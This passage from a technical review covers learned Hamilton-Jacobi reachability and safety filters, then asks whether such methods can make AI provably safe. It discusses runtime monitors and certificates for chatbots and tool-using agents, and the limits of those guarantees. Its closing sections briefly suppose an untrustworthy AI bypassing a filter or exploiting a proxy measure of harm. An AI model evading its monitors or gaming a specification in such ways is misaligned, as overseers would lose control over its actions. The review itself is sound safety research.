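The correction can also shrink the certified volume considerably, because a single bad region raises the threshold everywhere. *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) therefore allows some sampled states to lead to crashes and weakens the guarantee accordingly. On the three-car problem, the certified volume rose from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share of that volume fell from 99.999% to 99.974%, a 26-fold increase in the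 permitted share of unsafe states.

*Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) accounts for disturbances by using a known limit on how far they can push a vehicle from its simulated position to bound the loss of margin. It certifies, with a probability of at least 1 − ε, that a state belongs to a learned set of states from which the vehicle can reach a goal without failing.

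A guarantee without probabilities must also cover states that were never sampled. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) provides one by proving a bound on how much the network violates the equation anywhere in the region of interest. It uses this bound to derive one tube that is guaranteed to contain the true tube and another that is guaranteed to lie inside it. Other deterministic methods track an entire set of states through the combined system and controller. Wang and colleagues, in their overview of safety certificates, say the main difficulty is propagating a set through the network's nonlinearities.

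### Making the errors safer

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024) changed the training itself in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*. They traced part of DeepReach's loss of accuracy on complex systems to the terminal condition, which the network met only approximately. They therefore built g into the formula for V, so the network learns only a correction that is zero at the terminal time.

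*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (Feng, Qiu and Bansal, 2025) adds training examples with approximate answers. Model predictive control simulates possible command sequences and picks a good one, and the network is trained to match the lowest margin along the resulting trajectory. If no disturbance acts, a trajectory that stays safe proves that its starting state is safe. The network still has to estimate the values between the examples, so the method improves accuracy but does not certify the tube.

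Neither change controls whether the error is optimistic or pessimistic. For the falling drone at 2 m/s, the optimistic guess h − s²/10 has a penalty of 0.6 and the pessimistic guess h − s²/5 has a penalty of 0.8, although only the optimistic guess can cause a crash. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) shifts the training target by a margin ε towards pessimism and penalizes optimistic errors more heavily. A further term stops the network from marking every state as unsafe.

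They proved that the exact solution of this shifted problem gives a tube that contains the true one, with values at most ετ too low over a period τ. The trained network only approximates that solution, so the theorem does not certify it. For the network, they estimate from samples, with 99.9% confidence, that the violation stays below a measured limit on 99% of the sampled region. A certificate would require the limit to hold everywhere.

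Givens and colleagues also tested the networks as safety filters in the two-vehicle game. The evader flew straight unless the filter intervened, and every run began from a state that a grid solution had confirmed as safe. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision.

| Dimensions and pursuer | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, always turns towards the evader | 17.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
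| 3, learned worst case | 21.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 6, always turns towards the evader | 14.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| 6, learned worst case | 16.0% | 9.8% | 7.8% |

The pessimistic training helped in every case and barely increased interventions. But an exact value function should have prevented nearly all of these collisions, and in six dimensions ConDR still failed in up to 7.8% of runs.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) use a program that searches for states that a neural network wrongly treats as safe and retrains the network on them. This enlarged the certified region and made certification faster on every benchmark they tried.

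Engineers have meanwhile put learned tubes on real vehicles without a certificate. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) installed one on a full-size car and asked a professional driver to try to leave the marked course. The car's centre of gravity stayed on the course in every session, at speeds of up to 20.8 m/s and close to the tyres' limit. The researchers call their tube an "uncertified certificate" and present the result as purely empirical.

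Their network takes the road's friction coefficient as an input. In simulations with the correct value of 0.92, all 30 runs stayed on the course. With an error of 0.2 in either direction, the car left the course in at least 40% of runs, and with an error of 0.3, it did so in roughly 90%. A certificate for the tube would not have removed this danger, because it would have depended on the same assumed friction.

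### Learning the value function from experience

DeepReach needs a formula for the dynamics in order to calculate H. Reinforcement learning can manage with a simulator that returns the next state. It normally adds up scores over time, however, and a sum can hide one crash among many good moments. For safety, the learner has to keep track of the lowest margin instead. If time advances in steps, the value function satisfies

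V(x) = min{ g(x), max over a, then min over b, of V(next state) }.

Any constant lower than g also satisfies this equation, so repeated updates from a bad first guess may never reach the right answer. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues solved this problem in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a separate paper from the general safety framework. Without a disturbance, their equation is

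V(x) = (1 − γ) g(x) + γ min{ g(x), max over a of V(next state) },

where γ is now a discount factor slightly below 1. One way to read it is that the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at the present step, in which case the lowest margin from here on is simply g(x).

Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most D at any state. Taking a minimum or a maximum cannot widen the gap, and multiplying by γ narrows it, so after one update the guesses differ by at most γD. Repeating the update therefore brings every initial guess closer to the same solution.

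Discounting makes the value too optimistic about distant dangers. The drone at 0.50 m, falling at 2 m/s, has a true value of −0.07 m under the full disturbance. With 100 steps per second and γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about +0.03 m, so it counts as safe even though the disturbance can force it to crash. With γ = 0.999, the value is about −0.06 m, which has the correct sign. Training should therefore move γ towards 1, although each update then narrows the gap between guesses by less.

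For systems small enough for a grid, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) gives lower bounds on the true values and, when the set of commands is finite, upper bounds too. The bounds account for the spacing of the grid, which ToolboxLS does not. In the discounted problem of reaching a goal safely, they hold after every update. The guarantee is deterministic, but the method still needs the computation and memory of a full grid.

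Reinforcement learning has been applied to systems with many more state variables, but with weaker evidence of safety. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, trained a filter for a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables. Their network estimates the value of each combination of state, command and disturbance, so the filter can compare commands without a formula for the dynamics. The filter corrects commands early and gently, like the barrier filters in the previous section.

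The robot stayed safe in all 50 trials with this filter against a disturbance trained to make it fail, compared with 38% of trials with a switching filter and 16% with no filter. The switching filter probably did worse because it intervenes only when almost no safety margin is left, where a small error in the network matters most. Fifty successes in 50 trials are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. The safety proof by Oh and colleagues applies to the exact value function, which the network only approximates.

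## Can these methods make AI provably safe?

In most of the examples so far, an engineer could write down how the machine moves and which states count as failure. Some AI researchers want similar safety guarantees for AI systems in general, including ones that write software, give advice or operate laboratory equipment. Reachability already provides such guarantees for small physical systems, so it helps show what a proof of safety needs and which parts become difficult outside robotics.

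### What the advocates ask for

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful computers should refuse to run any program without a mathematical proof that it meets a stated specification. The same rule would apply to dangerous equipment. If terrorists used AI to design a virus, for example, a DNA synthesis machine would not make it without a proof of safety. The proposal relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. An AI that nobody understands could search for the proof, and people would need to trust only the specification and the checking program, which can be as short as 300 lines.

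Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a capable adversary may find it. Reachability is similar in that, from a given state, either the controller can keep the system safe or the disturbance can force a failure. In both cases, however, the conclusion is about a mathematical model, and a proof inside the model cannot establish that the real system behaves the same way.

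*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the same year, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published a plan by Dalrymple, who worked there, for Safeguarded AI, a research programme on this approach.

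### How reachability fits the three parts

| Part | In reachability | For the falling drone |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Dynamics f(x, a, b) and a bound on the disturbance b | Net thrust of up to 5 m/s², disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² |
| Safety specification | Failure set, where g(x) ≤ 0 | Height of zero or less |
| Verifier | Check on a value function V | Check on V = h − s²/7 |

The world model closely matches the models used in reachability methods. Dalrymple and colleagues formally define it as a function that takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. A disturbance bound is a simple case, in which each allowed disturbance leads to one definite next state and the model includes all of these states without ranking them by likelihood.

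The value function serves as the certificate, and it can be checked without knowing how it was computed. For a smooth V, it is enough to check that, at every state where V is positive, V is no greater than g and some command keeps V from falling under the worst disturbance (H(x, D_x V) ≥ 0). The drone's true value function passes, as does the pessimistic guess h − s²/5 from the previous section, but the optimistic guess h − s²/10 fails. An inaccurate certificate can therefore still be sound, as long as its errors are on the cautious side.

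For a large system, even the check takes a lot of computation because it has to cover every state. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 to Level 10 and want at least Level 8 for a strong guarantee. An exact value function would reach Level 9, which requires a sound bound on the probability of failure, because here that bound is zero. A grid solution from ToolboxLS falls short unless someone also bounds its numerical error. Lin and Bansal's sampling method ranks above ordinary trial runs and comes closest to Level 8, which requires a known limit on how much the tests have left uncovered.

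This mapping is only an analogy, because neither proposal cites Mitchell or HJ reachability. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that engineers routinely prove that a controller will keep a drone or robot in a safe region, but they cite other work on control.

### Filters that take instructions in words

A household robot may have to avoid a wine bottle in one task and pick it up in the next. An ordinary safety filter must be recomputed or retrained whenever the failure set changes. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes the failure set as a written instruction, such as "avoid the milk box".

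Their filter computes its state with part of π0.5, a network that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, instead of using a list of positions and velocities. This part condenses two camera views, the written constraint and the robot's joint readings into 2,048 numbers, a learned representation called a latent state. A second network, trained with the discounted safety equation from the previous section, estimates the value of each possible action from that state. The filter lets an action through if its estimated value is above a small margin. Otherwise it samples alternatives and, among those that pass the same test, picks the one closest to the original action.

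In one simulated task, Safe Grab, a robot arm had to put a block in a goal area while avoiding one or two named objects, chosen from a milk box, a wine bottle and a book. The arm's ordinary controller did not account for this constraint. The table shows the results over 50 scenes.

| Setting | Collisions | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 76% | 100% |
| Filter using camera images | 46% | 40% |
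| Filter using exact object positions | 46% | 60% |

The filter prevented about two-fifths of the collisions but made the robot fail most of its tasks. Giving it exact positions helped the robot finish more often but didn't reduce collisions. Poor vision therefore cannot fully explain the remaining collisions, and errors in the learned value function are a likely cause. In a second task, wiping a surface, vision mattered more. Collisions fell from 84% to 72% with camera images and to 48% with exact positions.

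The filter did respond to the words. In Safe Grab scenes with one forbidden and one permitted object, the arm hit the forbidden object in 26% of runs and touched the permitted one in 74%. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 52% and 60%, so most of the difference disappeared.

Training also required a way to decide which states were failures. Tabbara and colleagues asked eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, to judge 250 scenes with a failure and 250 without. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognized 95.2% of the safe scenes but only 56.4% of the failures. The researchers therefore defined failure by distances in the simulator. The written instruction only selected among failure sets they had already defined numerically. Newer models may recognize more failures, but the value function would treat the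 states leading to any missed failure as safe.

Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter does not guarantee that the robot will obey the constraint. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a similar filter on four types of two-armed robot and found that it also reduced collisions on a fifth. A weaker, probabilistic guarantee may be possible. The paper cites other work that gives learned filters such a guarantee using conformal prediction, a statistical method that bounds a model's errors by testing it on fresh examples. The guarantee would depend on the test situations resembling those in use, and on the failure labels being right.

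A safety filter can reduce failures without guaranteeing safety. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a real robot hand that moved a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck into requested positions. With motion-capture cameras tracking the object, a learned filter cut drops from 16 to 4, while the share of goals reached fell from 95.2% to 91.5%. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46. The filter learns corrections to the hand's actions and does not use an HJ value function to choose them. The failure set was also unusually simple, since an object far enough from the hand must have fallen.

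### Filters for chatbots and software agents

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) extends reachability to conversations. The state is the AI's internal representation of the conversation so far, the command is its next reply, and the disturbance is the person's response. Suppose a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to put a bowl in the microwave does no immediate harm, but the child might choose a metal bowl. A filter that looks ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

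Bajcsy and Fisac's work has a documented link to Mitchell, because they cite the 2005 paper among the sources for their value function. None of these papers attributes a view on AI safety to Mitchell.

The proposed filter has a fallback policy designed only for safety, and a monitor that predicts whether the fallback would still work after a given reply. If not, the filter replaces the reply. Bajcsy and Fisac state a theorem that if the monitor accepts the starting state, the conversation never enters the failure set, whatever the main AI proposes and whatever the person does within the predicted range. As with the learning quadrotor, the guarantee does not depend on how the supervised controller works.

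The theorem holds only if the monitor is accurate, and its failure set contains only states in which the AI itself judges that something may have gone wrong. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish these from states in which a person has actually been harmed. They note that a chatbot may not detect the psychological effect of a racist remark, in which case the conversation would count as safe under the theorem.

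Bajcsy and Fisac's equation for the ideal filter has a further gap because it averages over what the AI may observe next. Suppose two observations are equally likely and lead to values of +1 and −0.5. The average is +0.25, so the filter accepts the reply, but half the time the conversation moves to a state where failure may be unavoidable. To cover every case, the filter would have to use the worst observation instead of the average. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to support only statistical assurances in the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare catastrophes.

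*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) proposes control-theoretic guardrails for generative AI systems that take actions as well as produce text. It cites DeepReach and the 2019 paper that combined HJ reachability with reinforcement learning.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) deals with language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools. It treats the language model as the controller and the surrounding software as the system under control. HJ reachability needs a model of the dynamics, which nobody has for such software. The method instead uses logs of past tool calls to find a set of models compatible with the data, then computes the worst-case risk of irreversible harm over that set.

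As a simplified example, suppose the logs contain 1,000 calls of one type, none of which caused irreversible harm. If they are a fair sample, the true chance of such harm per call is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. If an agent makes 20 of these calls, the chance that at least one causes harm could be nearly 6%. A filter that limits the total risk to 1% would allow only three.

The certificate covers every controller that the filter admits, because it concerns how the software responds to a call, not how the agent chooses one. The researchers checked the certificate against the true risk and compared their filter with four alternatives. They also built a filter from the logs of a scripted agent and tested it with that agent and three open-weights language models. The language models are a demanding test of whether the filter works with different controllers, since they may combine calls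 in ways the script never did. The bound still assumes that the software will keep responding as it did in the logs. If a website or a human colleague starts to behave differently, the logs no longer describe that behavior accurately, which is the same problem the quadrotor had when the team switched on the fan.

### Can anyone write the model and the failure set?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. He argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes, and that a design simple enough to prove safe would probably need an impossible amount of computing power. The paper also quotes a claim that hard guarantees are impossible for adaptive, fallible systems in unpredictable environments.

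Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably argue that current physical theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. People are harder to model. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that social systems can be modelled precisely, yet they list a formal framework for governance among the unsolved problems. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and understandable, and suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and proving safety for all of them.

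Mitchell's air-traffic test treated every other pilot as an opponent, which worked because an aircraft can turn only so fast. Nothing comparable limits what a person may do after reading a chatbot's answer. If a safety proof has to cover every possible reaction, there may be no safe answer, because the person could always do something harmful. Covering only plausible reactions makes the proof depend on a prediction about people, which may be wrong.

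Defining the failure set raises a different problem, because people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default, and a different event would have led to a better outcome. Somebody still has to choose the default and rank the outcomes. A simpler measure might match people's judgements in ordinary cases, but a capable AI that optimizes for it may find cases where it doesn't match them. Better automated proof does not solve this problem, because a proof can be correct and still establish the wrong property.

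One of the advocates' replies is to include the model's uncertainty in the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a controller is provably safe in the model for n steps, it is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. Over that many steps, the bound is only 37% if ε = 0.001, but 99.9% if ε = 10⁻⁶. The formula helps when someone can justify a small ε, but nobody knows how to estimate ε for a model of society.

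Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need an accurate picture of the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But a model accurate enough for the AI may not be enough for a safety proof, which has to cover every plan the AI might adopt. The AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, and people may not be able to inspect its model.

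Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them. The system can also check its assumptions while it runs and hand control to a backup when they fail, as the quadrotor did when its measurements stopped matching its model. But a backup is useful only if a safe action is still available, and for many harms caused through other people, it is unclear what that action would be.

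Both groups of advocates recommend starting with specifications that are easy to write, and Tegmark and Omohundro say that work on provable safety need not wait for a definition of harm to humans. They suggest computers that nobody can access without valid credentials, and a plane that cannot be flown into buildings. Reachability was designed for problems like the plane, since engineers can model how it moves and list the buildings it must avoid. A filter based on a sound value function could keep the plane away from those buildings even if an untrustworthy AI were flying it, as long as the AI could not bypass the filter and the disturbances stayed within their bound. The filter would not stop the same AI from persuading a person to cause harm.
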